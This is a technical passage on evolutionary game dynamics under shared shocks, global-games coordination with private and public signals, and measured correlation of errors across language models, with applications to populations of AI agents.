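Fudenberg and Harris (1992), in *Evolutionary dynamics with aggregate shocks*, built this kind of growth into the replicator dynamics. Let $Z_i$ be the number of agents that use strategy $i$ and $X_i$ their share of the population. The number grows according to

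$$dZ_i = Z_i\,\big[F_i(X)\,dt + \sigma_i\,dW_i\big],$$

where $F_i$ is the average payoff and $dW_i$ is a random shock common to all users of strategy $i$. Over one unit of time, the shocks to strategy $i$ add up to a random number with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Shocks to different strategies are independent. The shares then follow the stochastic replicator equation

$$dX_i = X_i\Big[F_i - \bar F - \sigma_i^2X_i + \sum_j\sigma_j^2X_j^2\Big]dt + X_i\Big[\sigma_i\,dW_i - \sum_j\sigma_jX_j\,dW_j\Big].$$

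Without shocks this is the ordinary replicator equation.

It is easier to see what the shocks do by taking the logarithm of $Z_i$, which gives

$$d\ln Z_i = \Big(F_i - \frac{\sigma_i^2}{2}\Big)dt + \sigma_i\,dW_i.$$

The extra term appears because gains and losses of the same size don't cancel when they multiply. A group that grows by 10% and then shrinks by 10% ends up 1% smaller. Hofbauer and Imhof (2009), in *Time averages, recurrence and transience in the stochastic replicator dynamics*, therefore analyse a modified game with payoffs

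$$\tilde F_i = F_i - \frac{\sigma_i^2}{2}.$$

In the example, A's average growth is 0.05 per round and its variance is about 0.2. Its modified payoff is therefore about −0.05, compared with 0 for B, so A loses.

The penalty affects the shares only if it differs between strategies. If a single outage hits the users of A and B equally hard, both groups shrink by the same factor and their shares don't change.

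Whether to subtract a penalty depends on how the analyst measured the payoff. Hofbauer and Imhof show that the penalty disappears if the shocks are modeled with Stratonovich stochastic calculus instead. In that version, $F_i$ is already the typical growth rate, which corresponds to the geometric mean. An analyst who averages a group's percentage gains should subtract the penalty, but one who averages changes in the logarithm of the group's size has already included it.

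### Which equilibria persist

If a strategy is strictly dominated in the modified game, meaning that some alternative always has a higher modified payoff, Hofbauer and Imhof prove that it dies out with probability one. They also show that a population can converge only to a state in which everyone uses the same strategy. Such a state attracts nearby populations, with probability close to one, if it is a strict equilibrium of the modified game. For strategy $k$ this requires

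$$a_{kk} - \frac{\sigma_k^2}{2} > a_{jk} - \frac{\sigma_j^2}{2} \quad\text{for every other strategy } j,$$

where $a_{jk}$ is the payoff of $j$ against $k$. This improves on Imhof (2005), in *The long-run behavior of the stochastic replicator dynamics*, which required $a_{kk}$ to exceed every $a_{jk}$ by the full $\sigma_k^2$.

Shocks can thus destroy an equilibrium of the original game or create a new stable state. Imhof's example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier ($T = 1.5$ and $S = -0.5$), a defector earns 0.5 more than a cooperator would against either type of opponent. But if $\sigma_D^2 > \sigma_C^2 + 1$, the larger penalty on defection outweighs this advantage, and defectors die out from any starting mix. Everyone then earns 1 on average instead of 0. This result requires defectors to face much stronger shared shocks than cooperators, and the model includes no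 mechanism that would produce this difference.

When strategies do better the rarer they are, the population keeps fluctuating around a mix. Hofbauer and Imhof show that if these fluctuations have a stable long-run distribution, the shares average out to the internal equilibrium of the modified game. In the two-service game, suppose that each group of users grows at a rate given by its payoff and that each service has its own shocks with $\sigma = 1$. The penalties are equal, so the average number of agents on A is still 600, but their formula gives a standard deviation of 148, compared with about 15 when 1,000 agents tossed independent coins. With a million agents, independent coins would reduce the standard deviation to 0.05% of the population, whereas shared shocks would keep it at 15%.

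If the shocks have variance 3 at A and 1 at B, the average number of agents on A falls to 500, though an analyst who knew the true average delays would still predict 600. With weaker shocks, the population stays closer to equilibrium. Imhof proves that, for any number of strategies, if shocks are small enough, the population spends most of its time near an evolutionarily stable strategy that mixes all the available ones.

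Even weak shocks matter in zero-sum games. If equally strong shocks hit all three strategies in rock-paper-scissors, the population no longer circles the equilibrium at a constant distance, and a result of Hofbauer and Imhof implies that no stable long-run distribution exists. The population spends a shrinking fraction of its time in states where all three strategies are common.

Shared shocks can also help determine which of several equilibria a population reaches. With the two communication standards, the ordinary replicator dynamics can lead to universal use of either one, depending on the starting point. *Evolutionary dynamics with aggregate shocks* identifies a class of games in which the long-run distribution is concentrated on the risk-dominant equilibrium. With two standards, this is universal use of the standard that agents would prefer if they thought others were equally likely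 to use either. Here that is the second standard, whose payoff is 1 when the population is evenly split, compared with 0.5 for the first.

### Learning from accumulated scores

The variance penalty comes from multiplication. Agents that add up payoffs don't face it, as Mertikopoulos and Moustakas (2010) show in *The emergence of rational behavior in the presence of stochastic perturbations*. Their agents are softmax learners that never forget, with noise added to the score $U_i$ of each strategy:

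$$dU_i = F_i\,dt + \eta_i\,dW_i,$$

where $\eta_i$ is the strength of the noise.

Suppose a dominated strategy always earns at least $v$ less than some alternative. After time $t$, its score is behind by at least $vt$, plus or minus noise that grows only like $\sqrt{t}$. The gap therefore grows without bound, and the probability of choosing the dominated strategy tends to zero however strong the noise is. Mertikopoulos and Moustakas also prove that strict equilibria of the original game remain stable at every noise level. If the game is dominance solvable, the agents converge to the one outcome that survives repeated elimination of dominated strategies.

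Their noise is independent across agents, but this step of the proof uses only one agent's scores, so it should also hold when a shock hits everybody's scores. Shared shocks do change how the mistakes are distributed before the scores separate. Suppose A pays 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability and B always pays 1. After 100 rounds, A's score is ahead by 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.5. If every agent has its own draws, about 14% of them have a higher score for B, whereas if they share the draws, there is a 14% chance that all of them do. An observer could therefore see a whole population favour the worse strategy for a long time, although it will eventually switch.

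The guarantee also requires that scores never fade. If each score loses a tenth of its value every round, A's average lead levels off at 0.5, while the standard deviation of the lead stays at about 1. B then continues to have the higher score roughly 30% of the time, no matter how many rounds pass. If the agents share the same draws, they keep switching preference together.

### Copying whatever has just done well

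Mertikopoulos and Viossat study agents that copy others on the basis of their current payoffs, shocks included. The copying rule from the first section belongs to this class. Shocks now change the shares directly:

$$dX_i = X_i\big[F_i-\bar F\big]dt + X_i\Big[\sigma_i\,dW_i-\sum_j X_j\sigma_j\,dW_j\Big].$$

This equation lacks the extra terms of Fudenberg and Harris's model, so noise does not by itself tend to reduce a strategy's share. If all strategies have the same average payoff and all are subject to shocks, one eventually takes over, and each strategy's chance of doing so equals its initial share. In Fudenberg and Harris's model, the strategy with the weakest shocks would take over.

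Shared payoff shocks can trap the population near an extreme, where almost no agents or almost all agents use a strategy. When few agents use it, there are few users to copy, and when almost all do, few agents are left to switch. Shocks therefore change the shares less near either extreme. Suppose 10% of agents use A, and a favorable shock adds half of $x(1-x)$ to its share $x$. The share rises to 14.5%. An equally strong unfavorable shock then subtracts half of the new $x(1-x)$, which leaves 8.3%, or 8.1% if the unfavorable shock comes first. Near 90%, the same effect pushes A's share up.

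If this effect is strong enough, a dominated strategy can survive. Suppose strategy $b$ always earns more than strategy $a$. Mertikopoulos and Viossat prove that $a$ dies out if, in every state,

$$F_b - F_a > \frac{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}{2}.$$

If instead the difference is smaller than this when everyone uses $a$, and no other strategy can invade either, that state is stable even though it isn't an equilibrium of the original game. A population that starts close enough to it will probably stay nearby and converge to it. The better strategy also always has some chance of surviving. Strict equilibria of the original game stay stable however strong the shocks are.

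When two strategies have a constant payoff difference, we can calculate the probability that the worse one takes over. Suppose A earns 0.05 more than B on average, A's payoff shocks have variance 0.2, and B has no shocks. A's advantage is below the threshold of 0.1, so B can survive. B takes over with probability 18% if each strategy starts with half the population, and 60% if A starts with 10%.

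Mertikopoulos and Viossat find that dominated strategies die out at any noise level if agents copy strategies based on their total payoffs since the beginning, because the shocks then average out over time. So when dominated strategies do survive, it is because agents react to the latest shock, not because of imitation alone.

*The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) compares three similar equations: one for learning from scores, one for population growth with shared shocks and one for pairwise imitation. Without noise, all three reduce to the replicator equation, so earlier we could use it without knowing whether it described growth, copying or learning. Noise makes their long-run behavior very different, so with shared shocks we need to know which process we are modeling.

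### How these rules might apply to AI agents

The last column of this table is interpretation, because none of the three models was designed for today's AI agents. The results are for the last example, where A has an average advantage of 0.05, the shock variance is 0.2 and the initial split is even.

| Rule | Long-run result | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in proportion to payoff | A dies out | Trading agents reinvest their profits in more copies, or an operator scales each group's budget by its latest return |
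| Copying based on the latest payoff | A takes over with probability 82%, B with 18% | Users switch to whichever set-up did better last week |
| Choice based on accumulated scores | A takes over | A developer adds up results over a long period and gives more work to the strategy with the higher total |

Whether it is bad for A to die out depends on what the payoffs measure. If they are profits that the agents reinvest, A ruins most of its users, and selection rightly removes it. But if an operator scales budgets by the number of tasks completed, the operator may discard a strategy that would have completed more tasks on average. It could avoid this by adjusting budgets less often. If it waits ten rounds and then scales A's budget by the average result, the variance of that average is 0.02 and the penalty is 0.01, well below A's advantage of 0.05.

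Retraining could resemble either growth or score-keeping. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on its own past choices, including each in proportion to the reward it earned. If the model reproduces the new mix exactly, every strategy's share is multiplied by its reward, as in the growth model. A training method that instead adds each reward to a strategy's softmax score behaves like the third rule. If an automated grader makes the same mistake on all of a strategy's outputs in one training round, the variance penalty applies to the first method but not the second. Real training matches neither description exactly. A grader that makes the same mistake in every round shifts the average reward, which neither method can correct.

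All these models assume that shocks at different times are independent. An outage lasting a few minutes may fit this assumption if agents adapt over weeks. A flaw that stays in a model for months is more like a change in the game.

### Agents that plan for shared shocks

Recent work on shared shocks mostly considers agents that plan ahead. It uses mean-field games, in which a representative agent responds to the distribution of a very large population rather than to individual agents. *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise* (2025) uses "common noise" and "aggregate shock" interchangeably for randomness that affects all players.

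With common noise, the population takes a different path for each sequence of shocks, so an agent can't work out in advance how the population will develop, as it could in principle without the noise. *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent* therefore trains neural networks to choose actions that depend on the noise and on the current population distribution. In the two-service game, an agent trained this way could learn to avoid A after an outage at B if most agents had already moved to A, which a policy based on the usual 600:400 split would not take into account.

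*Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026) studies how agents can learn such behaviour from expert demonstrations. Here "imitation" means reproducing an expert's policy, not copying a peer with a higher payoff. The paper's algorithm trains agents to connect shocks with shifts in the population and with the best response to both. The paper also adapts fictitious play to common noise.

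Other researchers study populations that cooperate on a shared objective. *Continuous-time q-learning for mean-field control with common noise, part-I* (2026) develops the theory of a reinforcement-learning method for this case. Common noise makes each agent's problem depend on the population's distribution given the shocks so far, whereas individual noise affects only one agent's state. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026) is a book-length treatment of such cooperative problems. It also covers common randomisation, in which agents base their choices on the same random signal, which would make their decisions correlated even if the shocks from the environment were independent.

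These methods help agents respond well to shared shocks, whereas the replicator models predict what survives when agents merely grow, copy or keep scores.

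## Private and shared information about payoffs

Even when payoffs don't fluctuate from round to round, agents may have slightly different payoffs or different estimates of the same payoff. The population's behavior then depends on how much each agent can infer about the others from its own information.

### Purification: definite choices that look random

In the mixed equilibrium of the two-service game, every agent picks A with probability 0.6. Both services then take 4 seconds, so an agent has no reason to prefer 0.6 to any other probability. The value matters only because it keeps the other agents indifferent.

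Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, removed the oddity by giving each player a small payoff difference that only that player knows. Suppose each agent's own connection makes A slower by $\delta$ seconds, where $\delta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. If a share $x$ uses A, an agent prefers A when $\delta < 6 - 10x$. In equilibrium this has to hold for exactly a share $x$ of the agents, so

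$$\frac{(6-10x)+0.1}{0.2} = x, \quad\text{or}\quad x = \frac{6.1}{10.2} \approx 0.598.$$

Agents with $\delta$ below 0.02 strictly prefer A, and those with $\delta$ above 0.02 strictly prefer B. No agent randomizes, but an observer who can't see the differences finds about 598 agents on A, and this number varies by about 15, as it would if the agents did randomize. As the differences shrink, the share on A approaches 0.6. Harsanyi proved that this method can reproduce the mixed equilibria of almost all games.

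The argument holds only if the differences are independent. Suppose all 1,000 agents run on the same infrastructure and have the same $\delta$, but each believes its own is unrelated to the others'. They all apply the cutoff of 0.02, so with probability 0.598 they all use A, and otherwise they all use B. The average number on A is still 598, but the average wait is 6.4 seconds instead of 4. If the agents know that they share $\delta$, it becomes part of a known game. They are all indifferent at the new equilibrium, so the original puzzle returns.

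Correlated preferences cause a similar problem with two agents. Suppose P wants to match Q's choice and Q wants to choose differently, and each has a slight private preference for option A or B. If the preferences are independent, both agents can follow them and remain unpredictable. If they know they have the same preference, Q can predict P's choice from its own preference and choose the other option, which gives P a reason to change.

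A population also has to reach such an equilibrium. *Learning Purified Mixed Equilibria* studies learning in large populations whose members have slightly different payoffs. In games with three strategies, whether an equilibrium is stable often depends on how payoffs vary across the population.

### How private estimates leave one equilibrium

Now suppose agents have the same payoffs but don't know exactly what they are. Each agent decides whether to join a new data exchange. Staying out pays 0. Joining pays

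$$\theta - (1 - l),$$

where $l$ is the share of the other agents that join and $\theta$ is the unknown quality of the exchange. At $\theta = 0.6$, joining pays 0.6 if everyone joins and −0.4 if nobody else does.

If everyone knows $\theta$ and it lies between 0 and 1, there are two pure equilibria, one where all join and one where all stay out. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that a little private uncertainty leaves only one equilibrium. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) presents Carlsson and van Damme's example and extends it to many players. In a global game, each player gets its own noisy signal of an underlying state.

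Let each agent observe $x_i = \theta + \varepsilon_i$, where the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$, and let all values of $\theta$ be equally likely beforehand.

1. An agent with a signal below 0 expects to lose by joining even if everyone else joins, so it stays out.
2. An agent with a signal of 0.05 knows this about the others. It thinks any other agent has a 36% chance of a signal below 0, so it expects at most 64% to join. Its expected payoff from joining is at most $0.05 - 0.36 = -0.31$, and it stays out too. The same holds for every signal below 0.148.
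3. Now everyone knows that agents with signals below 0.148 stay out, which makes joining unattractive for signals up to 0.245. The next two steps raise the limit to 0.314 and 0.363.
4. The same argument works from the top. Agents with signals above 1 always join, so those above 0.852 join too, then those above 0.755, and so on.

Both limits approach 0.5, so in the only equilibrium, agents join if their signal is above 0.5. This cutoff is the same for any $\sigma$, however small.

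The lower limit takes 13 steps to come within 0.01 of the cutoff at $\sigma = 0.1$, and about 100 steps at $\sigma = 0.01$. Language models may not reason that far. Teo (2026) describes them in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* as level-k players, which reason through a fixed number of steps. Morris and Shin give a shortcut with the same result. An agent estimates $\theta$ from its signal, assumes that every value of $l$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and takes the better action. The average payoff from joining is then $x - 0.5$.

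The shortcut works because an agent can't infer from its signal how that signal ranks among the others. An agent with a signal of 0.5 doesn't know whether the exchange is poor and its signal is higher than most, or the exchange is good and its signal is lower than most. If all the others use 0.5 as their cutoff, then as far as this agent knows, the share of them above the cutoff is equally likely to be anything from zero to one.

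The theorem requires that joining becomes more attractive as more agents join, so it doesn't cover the two-service game, where agents avoid crowds. Its single equilibrium also isn't always good for the agents. They would all gain from joining together whenever $\theta$ is above 0, but most of them stay out when $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5.

Talking can help agents reach the efficient outcome, as in a two-player equilibrium Morris and Shin describe where both report their signals truthfully. This equilibrium fails if an agent would gain from the other joining even while staying out itself, because that agent then has a reason to exaggerate its signal.

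### When a shared signal brings back several equilibria

In *Crises and Prices*, Angeletos and Werning review the standard version with a shared signal, called a regime-change game. In a bank-run example, many agents manage deposits in a fund that fails if the share of agents withdrawing exceeds $\theta$. An agent that withdraws gains $1-c$ if the fund fails and loses $c$ if the fund survives. An agent that stays gets 0.

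Each agent has a private signal of $\theta$ with precision $\alpha_x$, and all of them see the same public signal $z$ with precision $\alpha_z$. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so a standard deviation of 0.1 means a precision of 100. In equilibrium, agents withdraw if their private signal is below some cutoff, and the fund fails if $\theta$ is below some threshold $\theta^*$. Two conditions determine these numbers: at $\theta = \theta^*$ the share withdrawing is exactly $\theta^*$, and an agent at the cutoff thinks the fund will fail with probability $c$. Together they give

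$$\Phi^{-1}(\theta^*) - \frac{\alpha_z}{\sqrt{\alpha_x}}\,\theta^* = \sqrt{1+\frac{\alpha_z}{\alpha_x}}\;\Phi^{-1}(1-c) - \frac{\alpha_z}{\sqrt{\alpha_x}}\,z,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The slope of $\Phi^{-1}$ is smallest at $\theta^* = 0.5$, where it equals $\sqrt{2\pi}$. The left-hand side therefore always increases with $\theta^*$, and the equation has a single solution for every $z$, if and only if

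$$\frac{\alpha_z}{\sqrt{\alpha_x}} \leq \sqrt{2\pi} \approx 2.51.$$

Morris and Shin note that a similar condition applies when payoffs are linear in $\theta$, as in the data exchange.

With a private precision of 100, $\sqrt{\alpha_x}$ is 10 and the limit on the shared precision is about 25. For $c = 0.5$, the equation gives:

| Shared precision | Ratio | Thresholds $\theta^*$ at $z = 0.5$ | Values of $z$ with several equilibria |
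|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.50 | None |
| 30 | 3 | 0.14, 0.50 and 0.86 | 0.474 to 0.526 |
| 100 | 10 | Near 0, 0.50 and near 1 | 0.21 to 0.79 |

At a shared precision of 30 and $z = 0.5$, a fund that could survive withdrawals by half of its agents may fail or survive, depending on which threshold the agents expect. This shared signal has a standard deviation of 0.18, so it is much less informative about the fund's strength than any agent's private signal. But it is a good predictor of what the others will do, because they see it too. An agent with a private signal below $z$ knows that most of the others probably have higher signals, so it now has some information about its rank.

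At a precision of 30, the problem arises only for a narrow range of signals. At 20, there is always one equilibrium, but the shared signal still strongly affects the threshold. Lowering $z$ from 0.5 to 0.4, less than half its standard deviation, raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.77. Angeletos and Werning likewise find that reducing noise can make outcomes more sensitive to shared errors even when the equilibrium is unique.

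Better private information makes a single equilibrium more likely if the precision of shared information stays fixed. Halving the private errors doubles the limit from 25 to 50. But if agents also trade, their private information affects prices, which everyone can see. Angeletos and Werning show that more precise private signals then make the price more informative, and that several equilibria exist when the noise is small enough. They find similar results when agents observe each other's behaviour directly.

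The observations can also be private. In *Observing Actions in Global Games* (2021), each agent gets only a private signal of the difference between the share of agents attacking and $\theta$. Several equilibria are possible if the signal's precision exceeds $2\pi$ (a standard deviation below about 0.4).

### A common error that nobody can see

Agents that use the same model to read the same sources probably make some of the same mistakes. This common error has different effects from a shared signal, so the condition above does not apply to it.

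Suppose each agent's estimate of the fund's strength is

$$x_i = \theta + \eta + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\eta$ is an error common to all agents and $\varepsilon_i$ is the agent's own. Each agent sees only the total. We can extend Morris and Shin's argument to this case by treating $\theta + \eta$ as the state. An agent at the cutoff still learns nothing about its rank, because $\eta$ shifts everybody's estimate equally. It therefore regards every share of withdrawals as equally likely, and its expected gain from withdrawing falls steadily as the cutoff rises. Only one cutoff leaves it indifferent, so there is one equilibrium however large the common error is.

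The common error causes a different kind of trouble. Take $c = 0.5$, own errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a common error with a standard deviation of 0.18, the same sizes as in the middle row of the table. Agents withdraw if their estimate is below 0.5. Let the fund's true strength be 0.6:

- With no common error, 16% of the agents withdraw and the fund survives.
- If the common error is one standard deviation on the pessimistic side, 80% withdraw and the fund fails. Over all possible common errors, it fails 25% of the time.
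- If the errors were just as large in total but independent, 32% would withdraw every time and the fund would always survive.

With a public signal, the outcome can depend on what agents expect of each other. Those expectations are settled when agents share a hidden common error, but the whole population can be wrong together. An analyst who observed a sudden run could confuse these two causes, although better sources of information would prevent only runs caused by a common error.

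This calculation assumes that the agents know how large the common error tends to be. If they think all their errors are independent, they may use the wrong cutoff. The cutoff is still correct at $c = 0.5$, but at $c = 0.2$ they withdraw whenever their estimate is below 0.98 instead of 0.90, so they abandon somewhat stronger funds. They also underestimate how likely other agents are to act as they do. An agent with an estimate of 0.4 would put the chance that another agent's estimate is below 0.5 at 63%, when it is actually 76%.

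Disclosure could help or harm, depending on what the model provider publishes. If the provider discovered and published $\eta$, agents could subtract it, leaving them with independent private estimates. If the provider instead published the average estimate across its agents, that average would contain everything they collectively know, and no agent would have any useful private information left. With $c = 0.5$, both a full run and no run are then equilibria for every published average between 0 and 1. Agents that know their estimates are always identical also have no useful private information, so they face the same two equilibria.

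A shared starting belief can also act as a public signal. The calculations above assume that agents have no view of $\theta$ before they get their signals. If they all start with the same normal prior, and know this, its mean and precision enter the equation as $z$ and $\alpha_z$ do. Agents built on the same model might have such a prior from training.

### Language models in games of this kind

*Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. Thirty of a fund's 50 investors decide whether to redeem their shares or stay, and redemptions force the fund to sell assets at a loss. Each investor is a separate call to DeepSeek's R1 model, with randomness set to its minimum. In theory, everyone should redeem if the fund's strength is below 0.5 and stay if it is above about 0.77. Between these values, both outcomes are equilibria when investors know the strength.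 When they receive private signals instead, the paper's formula gives a single equilibrium cutoff of about 0.57.

More uncertainty about the fund's strength made the models better at coordinating. When they knew its strength, they all made the predicted choice when the fund was very weak or very strong, but they split in the middle range because identical prompts led to different beliefs about what the others would do. With private signals about its strength, the models formed a common belief and switched choices close to the theoretical cutoff.

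Anand and colleagues also ran 500,000 rounds of training on Q-learning agents, which learn the value of each action by trial and error. These agents coordinated on a sharp threshold when they were given the fund's strength, but redeemed too often when they received noisy signals of it.

As Anand and colleagues argue, the partial redemptions are evidence that the language models did not simply recall a known solution. This argument is less convincing for the private-signal version, where the cutoff is the textbook answer, although a prompt without the financial setting gave qualitatively similar results. The study also provides little evidence about errors shared across the agents' sources, because the researchers drew the signals independently and told the models so. It does show that agents on the same model can act differently even with identical information.

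*AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises* (Yang, 2024) found that Q-learning traders may converge on a currency crisis more readily than human traders, particularly when they are very uncertain about the currency's value. Yang recommends giving traders more accurate private information. This recommendation is consistent with the uniqueness condition as long as prices don't reveal that information to everyone.

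Some comparisons with theory are unreliable. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) compares language-model depositors with a global-games prediction for the run on Silicon Valley Bank. In the global-games model, depositors withdraw if their signal of the bank's strength is below 0.251. The paper sets that strength at 0.93, with signal errors of at most 0.05, so almost nobody should withdraw. But it reports a predicted withdrawal rate of more than 99%, so the gap between this figure and its simulation is not evidence about the theory.

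Other experiments add shared information. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), agents play repeated bank-run, debt-rollover and crowdfunding games, and each prompt describes the state at the end of the previous round, which resembles Angeletos and Werning's case where agents watch one another. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) corrupts the messages between agents in coordination games, whereas the truthful announcements in Morris and Shin's example arrive intact.

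*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) concerns focal points, options that stand out for reasons unrelated to payoffs. If the same options are salient to models with similar training, those models could coordinate without a shared signal about $\theta$. Anand and colleagues attribute the split among the investors in their study to the lack of such a focal point.

### How much must agents know about each other's information?

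Global games drop the assumption that everyone knows the payoffs, but they still assume that the agents know how the signals arise, know that the others know this, and so on. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, who developed much of the theory, discuss the objection to this assumption in their slides for *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (2007). Whether the equilibrium is unique depends on the relative precision of private and public signals, which is hard to argue about when nobody can say what the "noisy signals" are in real life.

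Some of these quantities can in principle be measured for AI agents. A developer could give many copies of an agent the same sources, record how much their estimates vary, and compare the average with the true value. But the agents may not know how many others run on their model or read the same pages.

Some theorists relax these assumptions. Ui (2023), in *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games*, studies players who don't know how precise the signals are, and allows the precision to differ between players. *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (2013) lets players start with different beliefs about the state. These different beliefs make other players harder to predict, which favours a single equilibrium. A sufficiently precise public signal can then ensure a single equilibrium instead of allowing several. A population built on several models with different priors may therefore respond to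 public news differently from a population built on one model.

The argument for the cutoff of 0.5 holds even if agents don't know the precisions, as long as an agent near the cutoff has no idea whether most of the others are more or less optimistic than it is, and everyone knows this. This condition fails for an agent that knows its model is unusually pessimistic. Such an agent should expect more of the others to join the data exchange than the shortcut assumes, and may join even when its own estimate is below 0.5.

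## How alike deployed AI agents are

In the bank-run example, larger shared errors did more damage. Researchers measure how much AI models err in common by giving many of them the same questions and comparing their mistakes. The results are much stronger evidence about correlation in agents' information and decisions than about correlation in their payoffs.

### Different models make many of the same mistakes

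*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It covers 71 models on about 14,000 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models on about 12,000 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On Helm, the average pair agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models picked at random among the three wrong answers. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

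Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often. But accurate models also tended to agree with each other, even when they had different developers and architectures.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between the errors of each pair of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. It did not fall when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

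Correlated errors make voting less useful. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three models that decide how prediction markets should pay out. Each was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but the error correlations were between 0.53 and 0.69, and voting added only one percentage point.

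Kim and colleagues and Spiro mostly studied models from 2024 or earlier. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested much newer ones: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models judged which response was better in each of 400 pairs from a standard test set. They were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open-weight models (models that anyone can download).

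Buying models from several developers may not make their errors much less correlated. Across six frontier models, Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40 between models from the same developer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that counting providers or model families may overstate how diverse a system is. Errors were much less correlated between frontier and small models, at 0.07.

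### The effective number of agents

The effective number of agents shows what such correlations mean for a group. By the formula in the section on shared shocks, the average error of $N$ agents has variance $\sigma^2[1+(N-1)\rho]/N$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one agent's error and $\rho$ the correlation between two agents' errors. With $N_{\text{eff}}$ independent agents, it would be $\sigma^2/N_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

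$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured $\rho$ for four small open-weight models from 2024. The models had to pick the true answer from two options, on questions about common misconceptions. Two copies of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, and two different models 0.40. Ten copies therefore count as

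$$\frac{10}{1+9\times 0.68} \approx 1.4$$

independent agents. However many copies we add, the number never exceeds $1/0.68 \approx 1.5$. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.40 count as 2.2.

Begin and colleagues also had copies of one model trade in a simulated prediction market. The market's accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% as they increased the number of traders from 5 to 40, while one agent on its own scored 70%.

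The copies in these tests can produce correlated errors without communicating. Suppose a model always errs on 20% of questions, errs half the time on another 20%, and never errs on the rest. If $q$ is the probability that a copy errs on a given question, the correlation between two copies is

$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\bar q\,(1-\bar q)} = \frac{0.16}{0.3\times 0.7} \approx 0.76,$$

although each copy generates its answer independently. The correlation for copies is therefore a measure of how consistently the model answers each question. It falls if we raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. In the tests by Begin and colleagues, it was 0.85 at a temperature of 0.3 and 0.54 at 1.0, with similar accuracy. At 1.5 it was only 0.21, but accuracy had dropped from about 70% to 62%.

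*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the two parts of the error, using questions that call for rough numerical estimates. Copies' deviations from their model's average answer to a question were almost uncorrelated (between −0.01 and 0.03). But the average errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.60–0.69 with methods that limit the influence of extreme errors. More copies would average out the random part but leave the model's bias on each question, which corresponds to the common error in the bank-run example. Adding other models helps little if they have similar biases.

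Giving copies of a model different roles has mixed results. Begin and colleagues reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 by assigning roles such as sceptic and domain expert. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), the correlation between a sceptic and an advocate on the same model ranged from 0.29 to 0.98 across datasets.

The effective number applies only to agents that face the same question. If 1,000 copies all read the same status page, they may all misread it, but if each fixes a different software bug, a weakness in the model affects only some of them at a time, and their errors largely average out. The effective number also doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Hossain and colleagues' three frontier judges count as only 1.4 independent judges, but their majority was right 93% of the time, while a mixed group of eleven frontier and small models counts as 3.8 and its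 majority was right 92% of the time.

### How much agreement should we expect?

Calling models too similar requires a baseline, and Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that the choice of baseline can decide the result. (Nikhil Garg is also an author of the 2025 study of leaderboards.)

Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. Two models each get 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right, and their errors are independent within each half. Both models are 70% accurate overall, so if their errors were also independent across the full set, they would both be right or both be wrong on $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of questions. The true figure is 66%, and the errors have a correlation of 0.19, because both models make more errors on the hard questions.

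Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each answer option's difficulty. On Helm, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

But the method infers difficulty from how many models fail, so it counts a blind spot shared by all the models as difficulty. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation between those models disappeared, and it returned as they added models from other developers. They conclude that the Helm data can't settle the question. On Hugging Face, which has a wider variety of models, they still find evidence that models with a common origin make similar errors. They also prove that a baseline with enough hidden factors can explain any pattern of agreement as independent behaviour.

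Whether to adjust the correlation for difficulty depends on the purpose. An analyst predicting how much 1,000 agents will fluctuate together needs the unadjusted correlation, because a confusing status page misleads them all, whether the cause is difficulty or a shared blind spot. An analyst deciding whether more varied models would help should separate the two causes, since a page that confuses every model would also mislead a varied group.

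The objection affects the measurements to different degrees:

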